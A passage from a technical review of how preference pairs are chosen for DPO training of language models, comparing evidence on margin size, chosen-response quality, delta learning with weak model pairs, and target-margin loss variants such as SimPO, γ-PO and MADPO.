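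The sweep has no setting with only narrow pairs. Even the minimum gap of 1 point lets in every wider pair, so the average gap there is already 2.1 points. The sweep therefore mostly misses the smallest gaps, where Xiao and colleagues saw the steepest gains.

At the other end, a minimum gap of 5 selects very bad rejected responses. The rating guide gives one point for text that is in the form of an answer and does not repeat itself, and a second for relevance, so a response rated 0 or 1 fails at something basic. Xiao and colleagues found that the win rate dropped with such responses, but Tsai and colleagues did not. This may be because Tsai and colleagues used a β ten times higher than the one Xiao and colleagues used for Llama, or because 1,815 pairs are too few to lower the win rate much.

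Sampling more responses had little effect on win rates under this method. With one, three, five or seven samples per prompt, the win rates were 44.90%, 45.96%, 43.90% and 44.15%. The average ratings of chosen and rejected responses, and so the average margin between them, also hardly changed, because the method keeps all pairs above the minimum instead of only the most extreme one.

### Equal numbers of pairs

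He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AIR*, balanced the number of pairs across margins so that the data didn't shrink as the margin grew. For each prompt they collected four responses from the model they were training, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, and four from other models. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scored each response from 0 to 9. They then built datasets of pairs whose scores differed by 1, by 2 or 3, and by 4 or more, and trained on each with DPO.

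The middle group did best, beating the narrow group by 1.3 points and the wide group by 5.4 on average across six benchmarks. On AlpacaEval 2, the differences were 3.4 and 7.4 points. On Arena-Hard, the middle and narrow groups were only 0.2 points apart, while the wide group was 11.8 points behind. He et al. report consistent results with UltraFeedback prompts and a different scoring model.

This is the best evidence for a peak that does not depend on the lowest-scoring of hundreds of samples. But balancing the number of pairs leaves other differences between the groups. Pairs with a gap of 4 or more come from prompts on which some models fail badly, and He and colleagues found separately that prompts with widely varying scores make worse training data. The chosen responses may also differ in quality from group to group.

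Choosing moderate margins also added little once He and colleagues combined it with their other improvements. In a step-by-step comparison with 14,000 pairs, it raised the average score from 42.15 to 42.60. Two of the five benchmark scores fell slightly, and one did not change.

### A rise, a plateau or a peak

The evidence is strongest for the improvement from narrow to moderate gaps. Xiao et al. found a rise of 15 to 20 points while holding the chosen response fixed. He et al. found a smaller rise using equal numbers of pairs.

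Beyond that, the evidence fits a broad plateau in performance better than a sharp peak. In the runs with 400 samples, the win rate stayed within about four points when the rejected response's reward was anywhere from μ to μ−2σ. Tsai and colleagues' results are also roughly flat, though they would be weak evidence on their own.

It is less certain whether performance falls at the widest gaps. Xiao and colleagues and He and colleagues found a fall, but Tsai and colleagues did not. In *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (2026), which trains models that take images as well as text, pairs with the maximum margin gave better overall results than pairs with smaller or random margins. Performance could still fall at wider gaps, because when few responses are sampled per prompt, even the best and worst may be only moderately far apart.

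A better experiment would draw a few hundred samples per prompt and reuse them in every run, keeping the prompts, the chosen responses and the number of training steps the same. Only the rejected response would change, from slightly worse than the chosen one to the worst available. Several training runs at each setting would show how much of the variation is due to chance. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) uses similar controls to study pair selection during online DPO, varying only the judge and the selection rule.

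Rerunning the experiment without broken responses would help show whether performance levels off as the margin widens or peaks and then falls. If the fall disappeared, the broken responses at the bottom of the distribution would be the problem, and developers could use wide margins after removing them. If the fall remained, the width itself would be a more likely cause. Repeating both versions with a higher β would show whether the fall depends on how far training lets the model drift.

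## Is it the margin that helps, or the quality of the chosen response?

Pairing a model's best response with its worst widens the margin but usually also gives a better chosen response, so either could explain an improvement. Some researchers think models learn mostly from the difference between the two responses, even when both are poor. Others think the quality of the chosen response matters most and that extra margin adds little once the two responses clearly differ.

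### Changing one response at a time

In the ice-rink pair, the keyed answer scores 2.0 and the essay −1.0, so the margin is 3. Replacing the keyed answer with one that scores 4.0 widens the margin to 5, and so does replacing the essay with one that scores −3.0, but only the first change gives the model a better example to copy.

The margin is the difference between two rewards, so changing it means changing at least one of them. Researchers can widen the margin without improving the chosen response by making the rejected response worse. They can also improve the chosen response without changing the margin by raising both rewards by the same amount. Improving only the chosen response is less informative, because the margin grows at the same time and the two effects can't be separated.

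### Chosen responses from weaker models

If the difference between the chosen and rejected responses is enough, a model should be able to learn from chosen responses that are worse than its own. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tested this by keeping only the UltraFeedback responses from models that rank below Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on Chatbot Arena. They trained two Llama models either with DPO on the pairs or with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone. The table shows averages over eight benchmarks.

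| Training | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | 63.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on chosen responses | 54.0 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the pairs | 59.0 | 64.5 |

DPO improved the 8B model by only 0.6 points, but training it to imitate the same chosen responses lowered its score by 7.8 points, so the improvement from DPO didn't come from imitating good examples.

A second test used the 8B model's own responses as the chosen ones and the 3B model's as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised the 8B model's average from 63.9 to 64.3, and swapping the labels lowered it to 63.2. The changes are small, but both are in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

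Geng and colleagues then tried the idea on a full post-training recipe, Tülu 3. The original recipe collects responses from strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, and scoring them with GPT-4o costs about $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, an 8B model whose only post-training was supervised fine-tuning. They used Qwen 2.5 3B to write every chosen response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B to write every rejected one, with no judge.

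The starting model averaged 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. Training on the small models' pairs raised the average to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original Tülu 3 data, even though GPT-4o rated the small model's chosen responses lower (3.98 out of 5, against 4.44 for those in the Tülu 3 data). GPT-4o disagreed with about a fifth of the labels, but relabelling the pairs with its preferences gave a similar average, 62.9.

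The 3B model is not really weaker than the starting model, though. It averages 57.5 on the same benchmarks and scores 63.1 on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 31.2 for the starting model. The starting model could have learned some mathematics directly from the 3B model's responses.

Pairs with chosen responses from Llama 3.2 3B and rejected responses from Llama 3.2 1B better separate the effect of the margin from the quality of the chosen responses, because the 3B model averages only 55.5. Training on these pairs still raised the starting model's average to 61.1. Its score on grade-school mathematics rose from 76.0 to 81.5, although the 3B model scores only 75.7.

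### Twenty-one pairs of models

To see how the size of the margin matters, Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets, one for each pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models ranging from 0.5B to 72B. The larger model always wrote the chosen response. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale of 1 to 5. The margin here is the difference between the two models' average scores, not between the scores of two individual responses.

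Performance rose with this difference up to about 0.55 and then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend. Xiao and colleagues found a similar plateau when they varied the rewards of sampled responses.

However, three datasets did not fit this pattern. Pairing 1.5B responses with 0.5B ones helped less than expected from the size of the difference, probably because the 1.5B model is much weaker than the model in training. Pairing 72B responses with 32B or 14B ones made the trained model worse, although the chosen responses were better than the rejected ones. In those two runs, DPO lowered the probability of both the chosen and the rejected responses. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is particularly harmful when both are much better than what the model writes, because the model then unlearns good behaviour.

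The models that write the chosen and rejected responses both change from one dataset to the next, so the trend alone doesn't show whether the margin or the quality of the chosen responses helps. Geng and colleagues therefore compared the best-performing dataset for each chosen model. Results improved with better chosen models until the chosen model was about as good as the one being trained, and hardly improved after that. DPO with chosen responses from a 3B model beat supervised fine-tuning on responses from a 72B model.

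This comparison favours the large models, since the 72B model had six possible partners and the 1.5B model had only one. That makes the levelling-off more convincing.

### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also prove a version of the hypothesis for a simple yes-or-no classifier. Each model is a direction in space, and its accuracy depends on the angle between that direction and the ideal one. Two teachers label the same examples, and the student moves towards the labels of the better teacher and away from those of the worse one. On average, it moves in the direction

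θ_c − θ_r

where θ_c and θ_r are the directions of the better and worse teachers, both with length 1. Let α_c, α_r and α_0 be the cosines of the angles that the two teachers and the student make with the ideal direction. The part of the move that points towards the ideal is α_c − α_r. It is positive whenever one teacher is better than the other, however bad both are.

The rest of the move comes from the teachers' errors. Write e_c, e_r and e_0 for the parts of the three unit-length directions that point away from the ideal. The student improves at first if

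(α_c − α_r)(1 − α_0²) > α_0⟨e_0, e_c − e_r⟩

The right-hand side is large only if the difference between the teachers' errors lines up with the student's own errors. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so this rarely happens. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of teacher pairs with accuracies of 70% and 60% would help a student that is 80% accurate.

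The left-hand side grows with the gap between the teachers and shrinks as the student improves. Training must also stop before the student fits the teachers' errors. The result assumes those errors are random, but two real models may differ in consistent ways. For example, if the larger model always writes longer answers, every pair trains the student to write longer answers.

### A fixed chosen response

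The evidence for the other view comes mainly from *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, which starts from the same 8B Tülu model. The researchers took prompts from UltraFeedback and Open Assistant 2, a dataset of conversations, gathered five responses to each prompt, and ranked them with a Skywork reward model as best, high, medium, low and worst. The table shows length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, averaged over three runs.

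| Chosen / rejected | Open Assistant 2 | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| None (before DPO) | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Best / high | 19.6% | 33.6% |
| Best / medium | 19.3% | 34.2% |
| Best / low | 19.2% | 34.5% |
| Best / worst | 20.9% | 36.5% |
| High / worst | 17.4% | 30.9% |
| Medium / worst | 17.0% | 26.7% |
| Low / worst | 15.2% | 25.8% |

When the chosen response was the best one, varying the rejected response changed the UltraFeedback win rate by only 2.9 points. Improving the chosen response from low quality to the best changed it by 10.7 points. The paper concludes that the quality of the chosen response matters most.

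The rejected response still had some effect. On UltraFeedback, the win rate rose each time the rejected response got worse, and the widest margin did best on both datasets. These runs exclude near-ties by design, so even "best" and "high" may be far enough apart to learn from. In Xiao and colleagues' grid, where the narrowest pairs were closer, the rejected response mattered much more.

A second experiment in the same paper controls the rewards more directly:

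| UltraFeedback subset | Average chosen reward | Average margin | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality, large margin | −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| Same chosen responses, smaller margin | −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| High quality, small margin | −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| Same chosen responses, larger margin | −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| Low quality, large margin | −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| Low quality, small margin | −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

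When margins were roughly equal, better chosen responses raised the win rate by 8.7 percentage points for large margins and 7.1 for small ones. When the chosen responses were identical, a wider margin raised it by only 1.4 and 0.8 percentage points. The win rate therefore rose by 2.3 to 4.0 percentage points for each extra point of chosen reward, but by less than 1 for each extra point of margin.

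This is the best evidence that the quality of the chosen response matters more than the size of the margin, at least on AlpacaEval 2. But the smallest average margin is 1.34, which corresponds to a 79% preference under Bradley–Terry, so the experiment compares moderate margins with wide ones. Rewards are also comparable only within a prompt. If the high-quality and low-quality subsets contain different prompts, the prompts may explain part of the gap between them.

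### The same formula supports both views

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* also works out which policy DPO would reach if training ran to the optimum. Let p_c(y|x) be the probability that response y appears as the chosen response to prompt x, and p_r(y|x) the probability that it appears as the rejected one. If the dataset draws the two independently, the optimal policy is

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · [p_c(y|x) / p_r(y|x)]^(1/β)

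When β = 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, p_r cancels π_ref, leaving p_c. The model then learns to write exactly like the chosen responses, so their quality limits the quality of its own. The paper uses this case to support its view, and adds that it would be unreasonable to expect responses much better than the chosen ones.

For other settings, the formula implies that a model can do better than its chosen responses. Suppose that the reference model uses the three required keys in half its answers to the ice-rink prompt. The chosen responses use them 40% of the time and the rejected ones 20%. Imitating the chosen responses would lower the model's rate to 40%. DPO multiplies the odds of a keyed answer by (0.4/0.2) / (0.6/0.8) = 2.67 when β = 1, which raises the rate to 73%. At β = 0.1, a common setting, the optimum is almost 100%. (This treats all keyed answers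 as equivalent, and real training stops well before the optimum.)

The formula also explains how a model can learn from weak data. It depends on the ratio of p_c to p_r, and neither matters more than the other.

Another theorem in the paper covers training in which the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model keeps writing new rejected ones. When β is small, every pair has a weight of about one half, so the average update is roughly

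(β/2) · ( E_chosen[∇ log π(y|x)] − E_model[∇ log π(y|x)] )

The second average is zero because a model's probabilities always sum to 1, which makes the pushes up and down cancel over its own samples. This leaves supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, plus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the experiments, this form of DPO reached 37.6% on UltraFeedback, compared with 35.8% for supervised fine-tuning. On Open Assistant 2, the figures were 19.0% and 18.7%.

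By the same calculation, if the model itself writes the chosen responses, their average contribution to the update is zero at the start of training, and the whole update comes from the rejected ones. This is close to the test in which Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model to prefer its own answers to those of a 3B model. They took the most likely word at each step instead of sampling, so the cancellation is not exact. Whether the update comes mainly from the chosen or the rejected response thus depends partly on which one differs from what the model already writes.

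This also explains why supervised fine-tuning helped in one paper and hurt in the other. The best responses in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* were worth copying, but those in the filtered UltraFeedback were worse than the model's own.

### Good responses with little between them

In *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) considered both the quality of responses and the spread between them when selecting prompts. They measured quality by the average score of each prompt's available responses, and spread by the variance of those scores. With two responses, the variance is (margin/2)², so ranking prompts by variance gives the same order as ranking them by margin.

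The UltraFeedback prompts were divided into thirds. One third contained the prompts with the highest variance in response scores, and the rest were split evenly into prompts with high and low average scores. Each response was scored by comparing it with a GPT-4o answer. The table shows AlpacaEval win rates after training on each third.

| Prompts used | Llama-3-8B, DPO | Llama-3-8B, SimPO | Mistral-7B, DPO | Mistral-7B, SimPO |
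|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random third | 13.47% | 4.90% | 6.82% | 4.77% |
| High variance | 8.59% | 4.23% | 6.86% | 5.03% |
| Low variance, low average | 11.55% | 5.17% | 7.20% | 5.20% |
| Low variance, high average | 17.73% | 25.24% | 6.65% | 5.79% |
| All | 18.19% | 17.54% | 6.81% | 5.32% |

Llama did much better when trained on prompts with consistently good responses than on high-variance prompts, whose responses varied widely in score. The first group also beat the full dataset with SimPO, and when a reward model supplied the scores, it beat the full dataset with a win rate of 27.59%. When GPT-4 supplied the scores, its win rate was 16.28%, slightly below the full dataset's but far above the 4.96% for high-variance prompts. For Mistral, the choice of prompts made little difference on this test. On a smaller dataset of human preferences, all the Llama results were within a point of each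 other.

The Llama results fit the view that quality matters more than the size of the margin, but Lee, Kim and colleagues did not divide the high-variance prompts by quality, so they never tested prompts that had both an excellent response and a wide spread. An average over four responses is also a poor measure of the chosen response's quality, since one excellent answer and three bad ones give a low average.

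### Rejected responses with equal scores

Cai and colleagues found that the source of the rejected response matters for code and mathematics, which implies that the rejected response does too. They first trained Qwen2.5 models of 7B to 72B parameters to imitate GPT-4o's solutions to programming problems. They then used DPO with another GPT-4o solution as the chosen response, varying only the model that wrote the rejected programs. Every rejected program failed at least one test, so all the pairs had the same margin by a pass-or-fail score.

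Rejected programs from smaller models worked better than those from the student's own model in all 18 comparisons. The 14B student solved 59.7% of new problems when the original 14B model wrote the rejected programs, and 63.3% when Cai and colleagues used programs from a 1B Llama model instead. In mathematics, rejected answers from a 3B model gave the 14B student a 1.9-point advantage.

A 1B model's programs probably fail more tests than a 14B model's, so a finer score might show a wider margin. But making the rejected response as bad as possible, by replacing it with gibberish of the same length, helped three of the four students little more than extra training on the chosen programs alone. Real programs from other prompts and programs with shuffled code tokens both worked better than gibberish. Rejected programs therefore teach the model something about code in general as well as about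 the specific problem.

Cai and colleagues also controlled the score more tightly. For each prompt, they took eight programs from the same small model and picked one to which the student assigned either a high or a low probability. They kept only prompts where the options passed the same fraction of tests and had similar lengths. With programs from a 1.5B model, the unlikely ones gave 63.1% and the likely ones 61.9%. The model's implicit margins during training did not explain which sources worked best either.

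*What Matters in Data for DPO?* provides weak evidence of a similar effect in chat. Mixing in 10% of responses sampled from the model itself raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% without changing the average quality of the chosen responses. That gain is larger than the difference between using "high" and "worst" rejected responses. The model's own responses helped here, which is the opposite of what Cai and colleagues found. In code, a model that has just imitated the correct solutions may produce wrong answers so close to them that DPO has little to contrast.

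### Pairs without a judge in larger projects

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open language models, describes a large-scale use of delta learning. The developers trained the reasoning models on pairs in which Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B the rejected one, for a mix of 200,000 prompts. They filtered the chosen responses by topic and for claims about the model's identity, but did not filter the rejected ones, because a wrong answer may provide a useful contrast.

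Part of the reason was that few openly available models wrote out their reasoning, so the developers couldn't collect responses from a varied pool as they had for earlier models. For the Olmo 3 models without long reasoning, they combined size-based pairs with pairs ranked by a language model, and report that the two kinds brought complementary gains. They also found that stopping training early was important, which fits the limit on training length in the proof by Geng and colleagues.

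Size-based pairs can work for reasoning even when both models are weak. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8B reasoning model on mathematics problems. Pairs from a 7B and a 3B model helped about as much as verified pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, while imitating the 7B model's answers made the 8B model worse.

They then kept the 3B model for the rejected responses and generated the chosen responses with models of up to 49B parameters. Scores on mathematics barely changed, but scores on science and code rose. The margin grew and the chosen responses improved in these runs, so either could explain the higher scores.

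Another of their tests makes it less clear what the model learns from such pairs. They paired answers from a single 4B model in all four combinations of right and wrong. The 8B model's mathematics score rose from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0% in every case, even when the chosen answer was wrong and the rejected one was right. Some of the wrong answers might have contained better reasoning, or DPO training could have a general effect regardless of the labels. A run with random labels would help distinguish these explanations.

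Other teams have had less success. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) started with a dataset of responses from many models, labelled by a judge, and replaced the responses with ones from one larger and one smaller model. The original data raised OLMo2-1B's average score by 4.8 points, while the size-based pairs lowered it by 0.1 on average across several model pairs. Six other models also did worse with size-based pairs than with the original data.

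Curci and colleagues think that using only two writers makes the label too easy to guess. If the larger model uses some feature of style with probability p_c and the smaller one with probability p_r, a rule that looks only at that feature finds the chosen response with probability

1/2 + |p_c − p_r|/2

If one model uses bold text in 80% of its responses and the other in 30%, the rule is right 75% of the time. In the pairs from Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B, the chosen response was longer 82% of the time, compared with 55% in the judged data. The proof by Geng and colleagues treats such consistent differences as unlikely.

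Using nine models to write the responses, still without a judge, increased the average gain for three of four trained models, but the gain stayed well below that from judged data. Style differences are a plausible explanation, but Curci and colleagues did not remove them to see whether performance recovered. They also did not test the pair that worked best for Geng and colleagues.

Some DPO failures may have nothing to do with the preference pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model for which DPO on Olmo 3's pairs at first lowered accuracy. The model sends each token to a few specialised subnetworks, and a mechanism for balancing the load among them was disrupting which subnetworks each token went to. With the mechanism off, DPO improved response quality without harming reasoning.

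### A minimum margin and a minimum quality

Both sides can accept that the margin and the quality of the chosen response each need to meet some minimum. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* acknowledges that DPO has little to learn when the two responses are nearly identical, and Geng and colleagues found that chosen responses from a much weaker model help less. A developer could reasonably start with chosen responses about as good as the model's own and rejected ones that are clearly worse but on the same topic and in a similar style.

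The two papers differ on whether improving the chosen response beyond that helps. Geng and colleagues saw little further gain, while *What Matters in Data for DPO?* reports gains of 7 to 9 points. The choice of test explains some of this difference, because the first result is an average over 11 benchmarks and the second comes from AlpacaEval 2 alone. In the second paper, the same improvement in chosen responses raised grade-school mathematics scores by only 0.7 and 2.8 points.

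But the test doesn't explain why the Tülu model scored 36.1% on AlpacaEval 2 with chosen responses from a 3B model, nearly the same as the 36.5% it reached with the best available UltraFeedback responses. The run with the 3B model's responses used several times as many prompts, which may have made up for their lower quality. Training on the same prompts once with each set of chosen responses, with rejected responses at matched margins, would show how much the model gains from higher-quality chosen responses.

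## Does pushing the model's own margin higher during training help?

Plain DPO already widens the implicit margin. Developers can widen it further by adding a target margin to the loss or a term that rewards separation. These changes often raise win rates by a few points, but the widest margins don't produce the best models. A margin can also grow while the chosen response becomes far less likely.

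### What a target margin changes

For a pair with implicit margin z and target γ, the loss is

L = −log σ(z − γ)

Training weights the pair's gradient by σ(γ − z), which is DPO's usual σ(−z) when γ = 0. The margins of 0.5 and 3 in the table come from the ice-rink pair early and late in training.

| Implicit margin z | Loss, γ = 0 | Weight, γ = 0 | Loss, γ = 1 | Weight, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
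| 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 1.31 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

A target of γ = 1 shifts the whole curve by one unit, so the weight falls to 0.05 at a margin of 4 instead of 3. Training doesn't stop at the target, because the loss keeps falling beyond it. Without a target, a pair with a margin of 0.5 gets eight times the weight of a pair with a margin of 3. With the target, it gets about five times the weight, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly count for relatively more.

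Two methods from 2024 made target margins common in training language models. Meng, Xia and Chen's SimPO uses the same target margin, γ, for every pair. *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, by Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, introduced ODPO, which keeps DPO's implicit reward but sets a larger target margin for pairs whose responses differ more in quality.

DPO can be read as setting a target for each pair. Its implicit margin is the policy's log-probability gap minus the reference model's gap, both multiplied by β. For the rink pair early in training, with β = 0.1, the margin is 28.5 − 28.0 = 0.5. *ξ-DPO* points out that SimPO replaces the reference model's gap (after dividing by length) with γ, which is the same for every pair, and infers that data with small gaps needs a small γ.

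To test this, the researchers trained Pythia-2.8B with SimPO on low-gap and high-gap data. On low-gap data, the win rate was 49.5% with γ = 1, 46.9% with γ = 3 and 3.2% with γ = 6. On high-gap data, it stayed between 30% and 32% at all three settings. However, they used β = 2 for the low-gap data and β = 10 for the high-gap data. With γ = 6, the target difference in average log-probability per token between chosen and rejected responses was therefore 3 for the low-gap data and 0.6 for the high-gap data. This fivefold larger target probably explains part of the collapse on low-gap data.

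### Larger targets for clear pairs or for close ones

*Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* (Sun, Wu and colleagues, 2025) introduces γ-PO, which raises the target margin for pairs with a wide implicit margin and lowers it for pairs with a narrow one, because narrow pairs are more likely to have unreliable labels. For each batch, γ-PO adjusts the targets to reduce the loss, which lowers them most for the narrowest pairs. A penalty keeps the targets from becoming too unequal.

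The table compares SimPO with two modifications, γ-PO and label smoothing. Label smoothing treats all pairs as equally likely to be mislabeled.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2, SimPO | With smoothing | With γ-PO | Arena-Hard, SimPO | With smoothing | With γ-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 54.3% | 53.0% | 55.4% | 31.5% | 36.5% | 37.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 29.3% | 28.9% | 31.2% | 20.7% | 22.2% | 22.9% |
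| Gemma-2-9B | 70.9% | 71.6% | 72.0% | 55.3% | 58.6% | 62.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 33.3% | 38.8% | 39.0% | 59.0% | 61.4% | 64.8% |

γ-PO improved all eight scores. Three of the four length-controlled gains on AlpacaEval 2 are below two points, which is little more than the standard error of about 1.4 that Sun and colleagues give for raw win rates. The exception is Qwen, but smoothing alone gave Qwen nearly the same gain, and it also gave Llama most of its gain on Arena-Hard. Some of the benefit therefore doesn't require a separate target for each pair.

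The targets also hardly vary for Mistral. Sun and colleagues plot them between about 0.23 and 0.28, and variation within that range can change a pair's weight by little more than 0.01. Such a small adjustment seems unlikely to raise the win rate by two points.

If γ-PO works by protecting the model from wrong labels, it should help more when more labels are wrong. Sun and colleagues tested γ-PO on the Mistral data with 0%, 10% and 20% of the labels reversed. Its gains over SimPO were 1.9, 2.0 and 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, and 2.2, 2.4 and 3.2 points on Arena-Hard. γ-PO still helped when labels were noisy, but its advantage did not clearly grow.

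Rho (2025), in *Margin Adaptive DPO*, recommends nearly the opposite. The method, MADPO, strengthens the signal from pairs with narrow explicit margins and weakens it for pairs with wide ones. It first trains a reward model on the preference data and then multiplies each pair's DPO loss by a weight. For a pair with a narrow explicit margin h, the weight is

w = σ(c·h) / σ(h)

where c is greater than 1. Suppose that h = 0.5 and c = 2. Under Bradley–Terry, 62 of 100 annotators choose the better response and 38 choose the worse one. MADPO gives a weight of 1.17 to each of the 62 labels and 0.71 to each of the 38, for which h is −0.5. The model then trains as if 73 annotators had chosen the better response, and the best-fitting implicit margin doubles from 0.5 to 1.

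Rho tested MADPO by training a very small model, with 270 million parameters, to write positive film reviews. A sentiment classifier scored the reviews from −3 to 3. When the model had written both responses in each training pair, MADPO averaged 2.23 and DPO averaged 1.62. When one response in each pair was a real negative review, the averages were 1.95 and 1.48. Strengthening only the pairs with narrow margins worked about as well as the full method.

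A lower β might have had the same effect. Doubling the best-fitting margin of every pair is equivalent at the optimum to halving β, and Rho tuned MADPO's settings while holding β at 0.1 for all methods. In the tests that separated the method's two parts, a pair counted as easy only if its margin was at least 7. The true rewards ran from −3 to 3, so no true margin could exceed 6. Unless the reward model greatly exaggerated the margins, MADPO strengthened nearly every pair, much as plain DPO would with a β of 0.05 or 0.025. Running DPO at those values would show whether adapting to each pair matters.

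### How opposite rules can both report gains

γ-PO still gives narrow pairs more weight than wide ones, so the two methods are less opposed than they seem. For example, with a shared target of 1, a clear pair with an implicit margin of 3 has a weight of 0.12, and an ambiguous pair with a margin of 0.2 has a weight of 0.69. If γ-PO raised the clear pair's target to 1.2 and lowered the ambiguous pair's to 0.8, the weights would be 0.14 and 0.65, and the ambiguous pair would still count more than four times as much.

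Both methods also reduce the influence of doubtful labels, but they use different information to identify them. MADPO uses a reward model trained on the whole dataset, so it can train more strongly on a close pair when the label agrees with the reward model and less strongly when it doesn't. γ-PO uses only the current margin of the model being trained. A narrow margin could mean that the label is wrong or that the model hasn't learned the pair yet, and γ-PO lowers the target in both cases.

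Both sets of results would fit a rule that strengthens close pairs when there is good evidence that their labels are right and weakens them otherwise, but neither paper tests this rule directly. Each set of gains also has a simpler possible explanation (uniform smoothing for γ-PO, a lower β for MADPO), so the gains are weak evidence about which pairs should get the larger target.

### Several methods in one set-up

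Researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with, so third-party comparisons are useful. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser, 2026) introduces a new method, but it also retrains several older ones on the same data, HelpSteer3, in which annotators rated how strongly they preferred the chosen response. A Skywork reward model then compared each model's answers with those of a DPO model on 800 prompts, so a 50% win rate means no improvement over DPO.

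| Method | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with targets set by preference strength | 50.6% | 54.8% |
| ODPO | 51.4% | 52.8% |
| γ-PO, applied to DPO | 54.6% | 49.8% |
| SimPO | 51.2% | 58.9% |
| New method | 61.5% | 65.3% |

The margin of error is about ±3.4 points. None of the three methods that add a target to ordinary DPO clearly helped at both model sizes.

The new method starts with targets set by preference strength and divides each response's implicit reward by its length. It then divides the whole quantity inside σ by a scale q, which a small network predicts from the prompt:

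(z − target) / q

The scale q lies between 0.5 and 2. If z is 0.5, the target is 1, and q is 2, the value inside σ is −0.25, compared with −0.5 without scaling. A larger q leaves the target unchanged but makes the loss less sensitive to a shortfall. To fit the scale, Khorasani and colleagues train five trial models, each on four-fifths of the prompts, and measure each model's margins on the prompts it has not seen. Prompts whose margins fall short of their targets tend to get a larger q. These prompts might be ambiguous or hard, or the trial models might be wrong about them.

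Without the learned scale, the 8B model's win rate was 56.6%, so the scale accounted for more of the improvement than the targets and length normalisation did. The pattern was similar on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The length-controlled win rate was 16.4% for DPO, 17.8% for the method without the learned scale, and 21.6% for the method with it. SimPO, which had clearly beaten DPO when the reward model was the judge, scored 15.3%.

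These results come from a single training run per method, and Khorasani and colleagues did not fully retune the older methods. The results for β-DPO, which adjusts β to each batch's average implicit margin, show how much that can matter. It won only 8.7% of comparisons in the 8B runs, with answers more than twice as long as DPO's, but it slightly improved on DPO for all four models in the experiments by Sun and colleagues. Rho notes that the adjusted β can become negative when a batch's margins are low, and training would then push those pairs in the wrong direction.

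The method in *ξ-DPO* rescales the margin to make the target easier to choose. If a_c and a_r are the average log-probabilities per token of the chosen and rejected responses, it uses the ratio

m = (a_c − a_r) / |a_c + a_r|

This is always between −1 and 1 and doesn't depend on β. For the rink pair, with averages of −1.0 and −1.1, m is 0.05. Training reduces the squared distance between m and a target ξ, which is the cut-off, set from the data, above which the method gives a pair little weight. Values of ξ ranged from 0.28 to 0.9. The method beat a carefully tuned SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points in length-controlled win rate across four settings. The main benefit may be that the developer doesn't have to search over β and γ together.

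### Better rankings without better answers

*RMO*, short for Reward Margin Optimization, rewards separation without setting a target. Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, add this term to the DPO loss:

λ · σ((δ̃ − δ) / α)

Here δ is the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and δ̃ is the median gap in a model already trained on the data. The term shrinks as δ grows. Its gradient is largest for pairs near the median, whereas the gradient from a target margin stays large for pairs far below the median.

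Ru and colleagues trained four models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on human preference data (HH) and used GPT-4o to compare their answers with those of the original models. With ordinary random batches, the added term raised length-controlled win rates by 1.0 to 2.3 points. The full method, which also filters the data and mixes wide and narrow margins within each batch, raised them more.

Their test of different strengths is more informative. As they raised λ from 0 to 3 on a 1B Llama model, the margins kept widening and the model ranked more pairs correctly, but the win rate peaked at λ = 2 and then fell. Ru and colleagues suggest that a very strong term outweighs the DPO loss. Meng and colleagues had reported a similar pattern for SimPO, where raising γ kept improving the ranking of pairs after the win rate had started to fall.

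*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) found a related trade-off using a different source of targets. Annotators would pick the stronger of two preferences, which should be easier than scoring each response consistently. For example, they might say that the preference for the keyed rink answer over the essay is stronger than the preference for "London, England" over "England". The method, DPO-PoP, then uses the weaker pair's current implicit margin as the target for the stronger pair. If the weaker margin is 0.5, the loss for the stronger pair is −log σ(z − 0.5).

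Chittepu and colleagues treat that target as a constant during the update, because otherwise the model could lower the loss by reversing its preference on the weaker pair. They also cap the target and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the model to keep training stable.

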